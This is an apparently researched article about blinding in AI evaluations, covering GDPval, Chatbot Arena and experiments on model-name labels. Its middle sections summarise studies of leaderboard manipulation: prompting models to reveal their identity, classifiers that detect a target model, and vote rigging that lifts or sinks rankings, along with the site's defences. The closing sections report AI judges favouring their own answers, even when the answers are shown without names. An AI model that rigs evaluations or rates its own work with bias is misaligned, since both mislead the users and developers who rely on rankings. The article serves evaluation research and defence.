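The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if correct and wrong guesses balance. One of their examples is an American trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans, had made the initial interpretation of a scan:

| Who made the interpretation | Guessed AI | Guessed sonographer | Didn't know | Bang's index |
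|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 557 | 427 | 756 | (557 − 427) / 1,740 = 0.07 |
| Sonographer | 418 | 573 | 764 | (573 − 418) / 1,755 = 0.09 |

Cardiologists who guessed were right 57% of the time. Both blinding indices are still small, because over 40% of the answers were "don't know". By a common rule of thumb, blinding has worked if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2, or between −0.3 and 0.3 on a looser standard.

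One group's index can be misleading without the other's. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also analysed, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. But 19 of the 21 patients who had sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real, giving an index of −0.81, so nearly everyone had made the same guess. Similarly, a grader who attributes every answer to ChatGPT will be right about all of ChatGPT's answers without being able to recognise any of them.

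When there are two options and nobody says "don't know", the formula that Ozcan and Allaf used gives the same result as subtracting the share of wrong guesses from the share of correct ones. The overall results of the four AI studies can therefore go on one scale:

| Study | What the graders guessed | Correct | Expected from guessing | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozcan and Allaf | Which of three models | 38% to 47% | 33% | 0.07 to 0.20 |
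| Jiang and colleagues | Which of five models | 27.5% | 20% | 0.09 |
| Vollmer and colleagues | With or without the guideline | 98.5% | 50% | 0.97 |
| Jonathan and colleagues | AI or specialist | 31.5% | 50% | −0.37 |

Researchers disagree about how to read a negative score. An older measure, the James index, runs from 0 to 1 and gives a perfect 1 when everyone guesses wrongly. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* objects to this because blinding is rarely meant to mislead people into the wrong answer. A report on a chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain’s extended triple-network*, says a Bang index of −1 could mean either complete blinding or unblinding in the opposite direction. The second reading is safer when comparing AI models, since a grader's wrong belief about the source can bias a score as much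 as a correct one.

Bang's index also works best with two groups. A study of several models would do better to publish a table of how often graders attributed each model's answers to each candidate. Such a table would show whether the orthodontists had recognised Gemini's long answers.

### Correct guesses without a leak

A high score in a blinding check doesn't prove that the graders were biased. In a drug trial, patients who feel much better may conclude that they got the real drug. Their guess is correct because the drug works, even though nobody told them which treatment they received.

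The same can happen with AI models. Suppose a grader believes that Claude is the best model but can't recognise its style. The grader scores pairs of answers, one by Claude and one by GPT, on their merits. When asked afterwards which answers were Claude's, the grader names the ones that scored higher. If Claude's answer was better in 70% of the pairs, the grader will be right 70% of the time. Bang's index would be 0.4, which counts as failed blinding on either standard, even though the grader didn't know who wrote each answer while scoring it. If Claude's answer was better in only 30% of the pairs, the index would be −0.4.

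This objection applies to the study of the cancer guideline. If the experts recognised guideline-based answers only because those answers were better, their scores could be fair. But an expert might also have recognised such an answer by its length before judging its quality, and then read it more generously. The experts guessed the source after scoring, so we can't tell from their guesses which happened. Vollmer and colleagues were right not to rely on the scores to make their case, although the scores may well have been accurate.

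Asking graders to guess the source before they score would ensure that the guess came first, but it would also prompt some to think about the source who might not have otherwise. A less intrusive approach is to look only at pairs that a grader scored as equal. Graders can't base their guesses on a preference in those cases, so any success must come from something else. Researchers can also ask graders to explain their guesses, as the organisers of one software conference did with reviewers who thought they knew a paper's author.

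### Removing the name and leaving the style

Some researchers remove only the models' names. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (Dinç, Akay and Ates, 2026), three doctors scored answers from GPT-5.3-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 40 questions that parents might ask about a childhood bleeding disorder. The researchers called their method "model-name blinding" and said that the doctors might still have inferred the model from an answer's style, length or formatting.

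Their coding system made the source easier to guess. GPT was "A", Gemini was "B" and Claude was "C" for all 40 questions, so a doctor who identified one of Gemini's answers could have identified the other 39 from the letter. A doctor who didn't know which model B was could still have formed a good opinion of it early on and carried that over to later answers. Ozcan and Allaf avoided both problems by giving every answer its own number.

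OpenAI made a similar admission about GDPval, its test of how well AI does the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human professionals, on 220 tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each comparison took over an hour on average. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

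The researchers removed the models' names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged to preserve the work as the model produced it. According to a footnote, the experts "may still have been able to infer model origins". OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The footnote gives no figure for how often experts recognised a model.

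Style can be part of what the graders are supposed to judge, which is a good reason not to edit it. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall in GDPval and was especially strong on appearance, including document formatting and slide layout. Converting everything to plain text would have made Claude harder to recognise, but it would also have removed some of the qualities that the experts preferred. Deleting citations has a similar drawback, because doctors can use them to check an answer. Removing the word "Grok" from a report, however, does not make the report worse.

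Researchers can also remove a clue before the answers are written. Ozcan and Allaf gave all three models the same instruction to leave out disclaimers, partly because some models write much longer disclaimers than others. Nobody had to edit the answers afterwards. Length was still a problem, since Gemini's English answers were about twice as long as the others.

GDPval's main results compare AI with human professionals, so recognising that a piece of work came from an AI could bias an expert's rating, even if the expert didn't know which company's model had done it. The experts rated 47.6% of Claude's work as better than or as good as the human's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the experts recognised the AI's work and that this made them 10 percentage points less likely to rate it that highly. With perfect blinding, the figure would have been 47.6 + 0.5 × 10 = 52.6%, which is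 more than half. The models' ranking against one another would have changed less, provided the experts recognised all of them as AI about equally often.

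## Chatbot Arena: what happens when voters know the model

Researchers asked the doctors and psychologists in those studies to guess where an answer came from. The published rules of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, don't mention a blinding check, so nobody knows how many of its voters recognise a model before they vote. Researchers have instead studied how voters could identify a model and how far they could then move the ranking.

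### Fans and manipulators

Suppose a visitor who uses Claude every day asks for the letter to the landlord and recognises Claude's style in letter B. They read both letters and vote for B, perhaps a little more readily than they otherwise would. A second visitor, who wants Claude to rise in the ranking, sends many prompts, skips the pairs that don't include Claude, and votes for Claude in the rest without reading the letters.

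A fan still votes partly on the letters, while a manipulator ignores them. In the formula w + r × d, d is usually small for fans, but there may be many of them. A manipulator has the largest possible d but must cast many votes before r is big enough to matter.

A limit on votes per person hinders a manipulator, but it is no defence against ten thousand fans who vote once each. Their voting records look normal, and none of them has broken a rule.

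### Asking the model its name

Voters on Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so they can ask both models who they are. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, asked seven models questions of this kind. With the most effective question, every model's answers included its own name or its developer's more than 90% of the time. Most models' answers included only a family name, such as "Llama", without the version, but that is enough to identify the company.

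The site discards votes from conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's identity. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), a language model has supplemented the keyword filter since July 2025 by labelling these conversations. It labels fewer than 4% of all votes.

Many people probably ask out of curiosity, so that percentage doesn't measure manipulation, but it does allow a rough estimate of what the filter prevents. Suppose the site counted these votes, and knowing the names made people 20 percentage points more likely to choose a certain company's model. With 4% of its votes affected, the model's win rate against an equal opponent would rise from 50% to 50.8%. That would add about 6 points to its rating, almost the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

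The filter can't catch a voter who recognises Claude from the way it writes, because nothing in the conversation shows that this has happened.

### Private versions under test

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of question to investigate Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. Some of the models were unreleased versions that developers were testing anonymously, and the researchers traced these by asking the models who they were. They counted 64 private variants from ten developers. Meta had 27, all in March, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Models can be wrong about who made them, so some of these attributions could be mistaken.

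Even if no voter recognised any of the 27 versions, private testing could distort the ranking. A developer that tests many versions can release the one with the highest score, and part of that score is luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model made by Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the difference. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

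How much a developer gains by testing dozens of versions is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in.

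Arena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of having found out which version voters like best. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome. Some of the researchers had submitted Cohere's models to the site, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks.

Since September 2025, the site has marked scores from votes cast before a model's release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a published limit on private versions (they suggested three at a time per developer) and publication of every score. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no numerical limit. It lets developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw unreleased versions.

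A new model is also easier to promote because it has few votes. If it has won 500 of its first 1,000 votes against equal opponents, 50 extra votes for it from its developer's employees would raise its rating by about 17 points. If it has won 10,000 of 20,000, the same 50 votes would add less than 1 point. The employees could also identify their own model more easily than outsiders could, because the company has records of the model's responses.

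### How many votes it takes

Huang and colleagues studied whether an outsider could identify a model without asking its name. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers to decide whether an answer came from a chosen target model. Half of the test answers came from the target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the seven models with published results, a classifier that looked only at the number of words was right 67% to 78% of the time on English prompts, and one that counted how often each word appeared was right 92% to 96% of the time. With the most revealing prompts, accuracy was above 95% for most of the models.

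This is easier than the task Sun and colleagues set their classifier, because the person trying to identify the model also chooses the prompt and can collect the models' answers to it in advance.

The researchers then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated manipulator voted for the target when the classifier detected it and otherwise didn't vote. They assumed that the classifier was right 95% of the time:

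| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model in the first row started with 20,071 votes. If it had won half of them against equal opponents, 696 more wins would raise its win rate to 51.7% and add about 12 points to its score. That can change its rank when the leading scores are close.

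The site chooses the models, so the manipulator has to send many more prompts than votes. If the site draws from 129 models with equal probability, each appears in about 1.6% of contests.

This rarity also means that a classifier with 95% accuracy could raise more than three false alarms for each correct detection. In 10,000 contests, the target would appear about 155 times, and the classifier would detect it about 147 times. If the classifier also gave a false alarm in 5% of the other contests, it would raise about 490 of them. The published vote counts are close to the number of contests in which the target would appear, so they seem to leave out false alarms. Votes cast on false alarms would be spread over many other models, so they wouldn't necessarily ruin the attack, but they could make the manipulator easier to notice.

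### Votes on other models' contests

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that a manipulator can change a model's rank by voting in contests between other models, because the site calculates all the ratings together.

An invented example shows how. The target is rated 1,060. A rival has played only against a third model, rated 1,000, and has won 60% of those contests. That puts the rival about 70 points above the third model, at 1,070, ahead of the target. Someone now votes against the third model whenever it meets a fourth one, until the third model's rating falls to 980. Because the rival's rating is based on its results against the third model, it also falls, to about 1,050. The target now ranks ahead of the rival, although neither took part in the contests with rigged votes.

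On the real site, the rival would have many opponents, so the third model's fall would affect it much less. But a manipulator can cast such votes in almost every contest, while the target appears in only about one in a hundred.

Min and colleagues tested both strategies on a copy of the leaderboard with 129 models, assuming at first that the manipulator always knew which models were competing. With 20,000 new votes, voting only in the target's own contests raised the target by about 4 places on average, and voting in every contest raised it by about 10. The target still rose by 5 or 6 places when it appeared in none of the new contests.

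The researchers then tried a smaller but more realistic version with 25 models, using a classifier to identify which model had written each answer. The target model rose an average of 5 places if the manipulator had the site's full voting history, and 3 places if they had only the published ratings. The researchers also collected 360 answers from three models through Chatbot Arena itself, and the classifier correctly identified the model behind 328 of them (91%).

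The targets were mostly older, low-ranked models, such as Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B. Models at that level can change places with fewer votes, as Huang's simulation also showed, so a gain of 10 places is weak evidence of how hard it would be to reach the top.

The links between ratings should also spread the effects of honest favouritism. If fans vote for Claude over Gemini more often than the answers deserve, Gemini's rating falls, and so do the ratings of models whose scores depend heavily on wins over Gemini.

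### A detector trained on imitations

The classifiers in Huang's study relied on word frequencies, which may work less well when two models write alike. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) instead trained a language model to recognise the target model. They taught another model to imitate the target, then blended it with its original version to produce weaker imitations. The detector learned to tell the target's answers from weak imitations first, and then from better ones.

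In each test, the detector saw an answer by the target and an answer to the same prompt by one of 11 other models, and had to pick the target's. These are the results on prompts from Arena's users, where guessing would give 50%:

| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 55.6% | 79.2% | 63.9% |
| Word counts | 70.9% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| InterPol | 90.8% | 100% | 94.6% |

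The first row is also relevant to ordinary voters, because length is one of the few features that anyone can see. Length was almost useless for recognising GPT-4o but often identified Gemini. If voters rely on cues like this, people with strong feelings about Google would act on those feelings more often than people with equally strong feelings about OpenAI.

Cho and Kim then simulated manipulation using about 140,000 real contests. Moving a DeepSeek model from 15th place to first took 76,900 prompts when the manipulator detected models by length, 69,500 with word counts and 59,600 with InterPol. For a Llama model that started in 45th place, the figures were 109,100, 85,200 and 64,700. OpenAI's o3, which started in fifth place, needed 22,200 prompts with either word counts or InterPol.

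The better detector reduced the number of prompts because the manipulator missed fewer of the contests in which a vote would have helped. The number of votes hardly changed. For the DeepSeek model, it was 8,188 with word counts and 8,137 with InterPol.

In all these simulations, the manipulator also voted against the three leading models. These votes made more difference than the choice of detector. Without them, moving o3 to first place with InterPol required 45,800 prompts instead of 22,200.

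### What the site does about it

All three teams simulated their attacks on stored votes without touching the real ranking, so their results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. Cho and Kim say their figures are evidence of relative risk, not estimates of what an attack on the live site would cost. Huang's paper, from early 2025, includes a note from Chatbot Arena that it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate the leaderboard. That is only mildly reassuring, because a skilled manipulator would try to look like an ordinary voter.

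Huang and colleagues worked with the site on its defences, and they judge a defence by how much it adds to the manipulator's costs:

total cost = accounts needed × cost of an account + prompts sent × cost of each prompt + cost of the classifier

They estimate that their classifier cost $440, which would be nearly the manipulator's entire expense on a site with no protections, but Chatbot Arena has always had some. A login requirement makes each account more expensive, and a usage limit forces the manipulator to buy more accounts. If each account could send 100 prompts, moving a model from second place to first would take 450 accounts.

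The site already had protection against bots and limits on use before this collaboration. In early 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Nobody has published a measurement of how much these steps reduced manipulation. More is known about some of the other defences:

| Defence | Status | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removing votes after attempts to learn a model's identity | In use | Affects fewer than 4% of votes |
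| Limiting how often the same prompt counts | In use | Removes about 10% of votes |
| Removing users with anomalous voting patterns | In use since September 2025 | No figures published |
| Ignoring unlikely results | Proposed | Cut one simulated gain from 9 or 10 places to 6 or 7 |
| Publishing slightly altered ratings | Proposed | Exposes more manipulators but makes the ranking less accurate |

The first two figures count all the votes the filters remove, whether or not those votes were biased. In January 2026 the site began applying its filters more consistently, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that this changed the rankings only slightly. There may have been little manipulation to remove, or the filters may have missed it. The changelog gives no count of manipulators caught.

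#### Spotting unusual voters

LMArena hasn't explained how it decides that a voter is anomalous, but Huang and colleagues describe one way to do it. In their method, the site uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user would be to make each of a person's choices, and multiplies these probabilities together. It then does the same for many simulated ordinary users. If fewer than 1% of them have a product as low as the person's, the site flags the person.

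Such a test would wrongly flag about 1 in 100 honest users, some only because they have unusual tastes. It is also poor at catching a manipulator who follows the public ranking in contests without the target, since those votes look normal. The researchers therefore suggest publishing slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who copies them can be detected. In their simulation, larger alterations caught more manipulators but also ranked more models incorrectly.

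None of this would detect a fan who votes only twice, both times for a model they like, because two votes are too few for a test.

#### Ignoring unlikely results

Min and colleagues tested a filter that removes individual votes instead of voters. If the current ratings give one model more than, say, a 70% chance of winning and it loses, the site ignores the vote. This filter left most of the manipulator's gain in place, and it would also bias the ratings. Suppose the ratings correctly give A a 75% chance of beating B. The site would discard every new vote for B and count every new vote for A, so A would appear to win every new contest. The filter would also make it hard for an underrated model to recover.

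#### Knowing who the voters are

Scale AI, a data company that runs a rival ranking, controls who can vote. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says that only verified users can take part, with one account each. Users can decline a comparison only before they see the answers, so they can't skip pairs that don't include their favourite. People who had taken part in fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95.3% of the total. A single manipulator would struggle to have much influence, but a company with many employees or supporters might succeed.

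### Style control

Arena also adjusts its ratings for the length and formatting of answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced this adjustment, called style control, after users wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Style control estimates what each model's rating would be if length and formatting did not affect votes.

Without style control, the site predicts each vote from the two models' strengths alone. Style control adds a term for each feature of the answers. With length as the only feature, the equation is:

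log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ × z

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The two models' strengths are s_A and s_B, and one unit of strength equals about 174 rating points. The difference in length is z, calculated as:

z = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer) / (length of A's answer + length of B's answer)

Dividing by the total makes a 20-token difference count for more between two short answers than between two long ones. The site then rescales z to compare length with other features. γ (gamma) measures how much voters like length, and a computer estimates it together with the strengths by finding the values that best fit all the votes.

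The fit can separate the effect of answer length from a model's strength because the same model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the fit attributes the difference to length.

LMSYS estimated γ at 0.249 for length, but only 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in length therefore adds about 43 rating points (0.249 × 174).

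Suppose A's answers are always one unit longer than B's, and A wins 62% of their contests, which is equivalent to a lead of 85 points. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving A with a lead of 42. A would then be expected to win about 56% of the time if the answers were equally long.

In 2024, the adjustment lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

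Scale AI found that its own users also preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful work.

Longer answers can also be better. A model that explains each step of a calculation writes more, and voters may like the explanation rather than the length. In that case, style control takes away points the model deserved. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and says it hopes to run randomised trials, which could separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

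#### Why it doesn't correct for loyalty

Suppose that some voters recognise A's developer and favour it, which adds a bonus, b_A, to A's log-odds of winning. B may have a bonus of its own, b_B. The equation becomes:

log-odds that A wins = (s_A + b_A) − (s_B + b_B) + γ × z

The equation always adds a model's strength and bonus together. If A has a strength of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.2, the equation makes the same predictions as if A had a strength of 0.3 and no bonus. No number of votes can show which is true, so the rating includes the whole bonus, which in this example is worth about 35 points. Length doesn't cause this problem because it varies among A's answers, while the developer stays the same.

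The separation isn't perfect in practice. If voters recognise ChatGPT only when it uses bold headings, only those answers get the bonus. The fit would then count part of the loyalty as a liking for headings, and would wrongly adjust the ratings of every other model that uses them. Manipulators' votes also still affect the rankings. When Min and colleagues repeated their simulation on a leaderboard that controlled for length, the targets still rose about four places on average.

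To estimate the bonus, the site would need to know something about the voter, such as which company they think wrote the answer. Its one clue of this kind comes from chats with a single model. Since March 2026, Arena has interrupted 10% of these chats to ask the user to compare two randomly chosen models. When it began counting these votes in May, Arena reported that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

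Of the results the site has published, this comes closest to measuring company loyalty, but it has other possible explanations. Users may prefer an answer that continues in the style they have been reading, or a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model started. Arena didn't publish the size of the advantage.

Arena corrected for this advantage by adding a term to the equation for whether a model comes from the same company as the earlier answers. The correction works whatever causes the advantage, because the same model sometimes has it and sometimes doesn't. Scale AI includes a similar term because one of the two answers in its comparisons always comes from the model the user was already talking to. An ordinary blind comparison has no earlier chat, so Arena doesn't know which company the voter prefers and can't make this correction.

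## Users told they had a better or worse model than they did

Arena's votes can't show how much of a model's rating comes from loyalty to its developer, because a model's developer never changes. An experiment can separate the effect of the developer from that of the model by giving people one model and telling them it is another. If two groups use the same model under different names, a consistent difference in their ratings must come from the names.

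*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind with 162 people in the United States. The researchers used three GPT models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three Claude models (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4), and ranked the models within each family as bottom, middle and top.

Participants first saw a landing page with a model's name, release year and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity, next to the scores of the other models in the family. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the models' positions on Arena's leaderboards. A third of the participants saw an accurate page. Another third (the "oversold" group) saw the page of a better model than the one they used, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. The rest (the "undersold" group) saw the page of a worse model.

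Everyone then did three tasks with the model, for at least five minutes each. They tried to generate an image that matched a target, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW.

The page never named the wrong developer. It always told people who had a Claude model that they had a Claude model, so the experiment tests the effect of thinking a model is more or less capable, not of loyalty to a company.

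### Ratings before and after use

Participants rated the model before the tasks, when they had only their expectations to go on:

| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate page | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

To compare gaps on different scales, researchers divide each gap by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. The result is called Cohen's d, which is not the d in w + r × d. Between the oversold and undersold groups, Cohen's d was 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the oversold group would have given the higher intelligence rating about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

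Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from lower ratings by people told they had a worse model than they did. People told they had a better model rated it only slightly higher than those who saw an accurate page (0.12), and chance could explain that difference.

The paper's description of the procedure puts the first survey before the landing page. If that were the real order, the page couldn't have caused these gaps. The description is probably wrong, because the rest of the paper treats the ratings as a response to the page, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for intelligence less than once in 1,000 experiments.

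After the tasks, users who had been told they had a better model than they did lowered their ratings, and those told they had a worse one raised theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close, and conclude that the ratings still reflected what people had been told. However, they don't give each group's average rating after use or test the remaining difference, so its size is unknown.

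The groups also used different models, because a family's strongest model can't be oversold and its weakest can't be undersold. Of the 54 oversold participants, 36 had the weakest model in a family, and 36 of the 54 undersold participants had the strongest. If the oversold group gave higher ratings despite having mostly weaker models, the page's effect was larger than the remaining gap in ratings.

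### How people prompted and what they produced

The landing page's apparent effect on behaviour was largest in the task with the funny phrases. Oversold participants sent the most messages, and their messages were the shortest and had the least time between them. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and more often built on the model's last answer ("I liked the animal theme, keep that but make it funnier") instead of just telling it to try again. The differences were smaller or less consistent in the other two tasks. The researchers chart these differences but don't give standardised effect sizes.

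The uneven mix of models makes this result hard to interpret. Someone who keeps getting dull jokes from GPT-3.5 will probably type "try again" more often than someone who gets good ones from GPT-5, whatever they read beforehand. Comparing the groups' messages doesn't separate the effect of the page from that of the model.

For the quality of the finished work, the researchers did separate the effect of the model from that of its description. They had GPT-5 score each piece and estimated both effects together. Moving up one model tier, for example from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Moving up one step in the description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which could be due to chance. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the description did not affect quality, which is a little too strong, because the margin of error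 implied by their figures runs from about −0.1 to 0.4.

### What predicted a change of opinion

The researchers then asked why some people's opinion of the model rose during the session while other people's fell. They tested three possible predictors, one at a time, and calculated a regression coefficient, β (beta), for each:

expected change in rating = β × position on the predictor

The predictor and the change in rating are both measured in standard deviations from the average participant. If β is 0.5, someone one standard deviation above average on the predictor should show a change in rating half a standard deviation above average. If β is 0, knowing the predictor doesn't help predict the change in rating.

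| Predictor | β for usefulness | β for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| How far the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence in using the model | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Both coefficients in the first row are compatible with zero. Each regression has one predictor, so β squared is the share of the variation that the predictor accounts for. That share is 25% for the largest coefficient in the table and about 1% for a coefficient of 0.11.

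So people thought better of a model when it beat their expectations, but producing better work with it made hardly any difference. Saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it went up, though, so a strong relationship between the two is unsurprising. The quality scores were also imprecise, with a correlation of only 0.30 with human raters' scores, about the same as the raters' correlation with one another. Random error in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero, so the table may understate how much quality mattered.

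### From a landing page to a leaderboard

Morabito and colleagues write that users' evaluations, including the votes behind public leaderboards, "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself".

The experiment doesn't show this for Chatbot Arena. Its participants read one model's name and scores, passed a short test on what they had read, worked with the model for at least 15 minutes and then rated it on its own. A visitor to Chatbot Arena compares two answers, such as letters to a landlord, without seeing the models' names, and at most suspects which model wrote one of them. Someone who expects little of AI in general can still say which letter is better, because the low expectation applies equally to both.

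In the formula w + r × d, r was close to 1 in the experiment because everyone had a name in mind, but r is unknown on Chatbot Arena. The experiment also doesn't give a value for d, because nobody chose between two answers.

The researchers recognise part of this. They recommend hiding models' identities or measuring what users expect, and say it is an open question how much blinding achieves when users can identify a model from its text. Their results are a good argument for blinding, and apply most directly to products that ask for a rating while showing the model's name.

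### Names on identical text

A better test for a leaderboard would be to show people the same two answers under different developers' names and see how their votes change. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with human voters.

The closest study is *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot called either DiscoveryAI, supposedly from an American company, or ZhengheAI, supposedly from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, participants trusted ZhengheAI's goodwill and integrity less (a Cohen's d of 0.26) but trusted its competence just as much. The chatbot changed people's minds by about the same amount under either name, and participants rated it about equally objective afterwards.

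This suggests that people can distrust a developer's motives without thinking less of its model's abilities. But Liu and colleagues invented both companies, so participants had never used their products or read news about them. Real companies may provoke stronger reactions. Each participant also had a different conversation, so they weren't all judging the same text.

Two other experiments concern expected quality rather than a developer's name. Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, report that raising people's expectations made them rate suggestions of equal quality more highly. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found that people who chose an "eco-friendly" small model were less satisfied and perceived lower quality than people who chose a large one. They call this a placebo effect, but the 365 participants chose their own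 model, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

#### An analogy from 2024

There is direct evidence on how labels change votes between two texts, but the labels were "Human Generated" and "AI Generated". Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, asked online workers to choose between a person's text and one by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1. The table gives the share of votes for the person's text:

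| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing a paragraph | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising an article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers could barely tell which text a person had written. They guessed wrong about half the time in two of the tasks and 43% of the time in the third. But a label moved their votes by 15 to 22 percentage points, whether or not it was true.

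Suppose a developer's name had a similar effect, and 30% of Arena's voters thought they knew which answer came from a company they liked. That company's model would then win 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 54.8% of the votes against an equally good model, a false lead of about 33 rating points. The real effect could be much smaller. People may care less about whether Google or OpenAI wrote a letter than they cared in 2024 about whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a voter's suspicion has less influence than a label on the screen.

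The text can affect ratings more than the label does. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated the quality of written advice. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 on average, and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60. The real source made about twice as much difference, in the opposite direction. Averaged over both labels, advice by a language model scored 4.05 and advice by people scored 3.46.

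### What AI judges do with a name

Researchers have run the missing experiment with AI models as the judges. Developers often use a language model as a judge because it can compare thousands of answers faster and more cheaply than people can. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write one blog post for each of ten titles. The models then picked the best post for each title with no author labels, with correct labels and with two sets of false labels.

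Claude picked its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% when they were labeled as Claude's, 54% when they were labeled as ChatGPT's and 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's. The Gemini label had a similar effect on Gemini's choices. Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% with the correct label and 51.4% when they were labeled as Claude's. When the judges instead scored each post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness, the labels changed the scores by at most 12 percentage points.

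Thirty blog posts are a small sample. The judges must have voted repeatedly on the same titles, because ten choices can't produce percentages such as 11.3%. Repeated votes on the same titles don't show whether the pattern would hold for other texts.

*Structured but Fragile* (2026) reports a different result for AI-written plans to defend computer networks. When researchers put a judge's own name on one of the plans, the average change in its score was zero compared with anonymous judging. That average may hide some judges raising their scores while others lowered them, and the test looked only at a judge's own name. Even so, the result is a reason not to generalise from the blog posts.

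### A preference that doesn't need a name

A larger study suggests that AI judges favour their own answers even when they can't see who wrote them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen, answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown without names and in random order. The researchers instructed them not to try to work out who had written each answer.

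A model that puts its own answer first isn't necessarily biased, since the answer may be the best. The researchers therefore compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If a model ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places. All eight models had a positive bias, ranging from +0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to +2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

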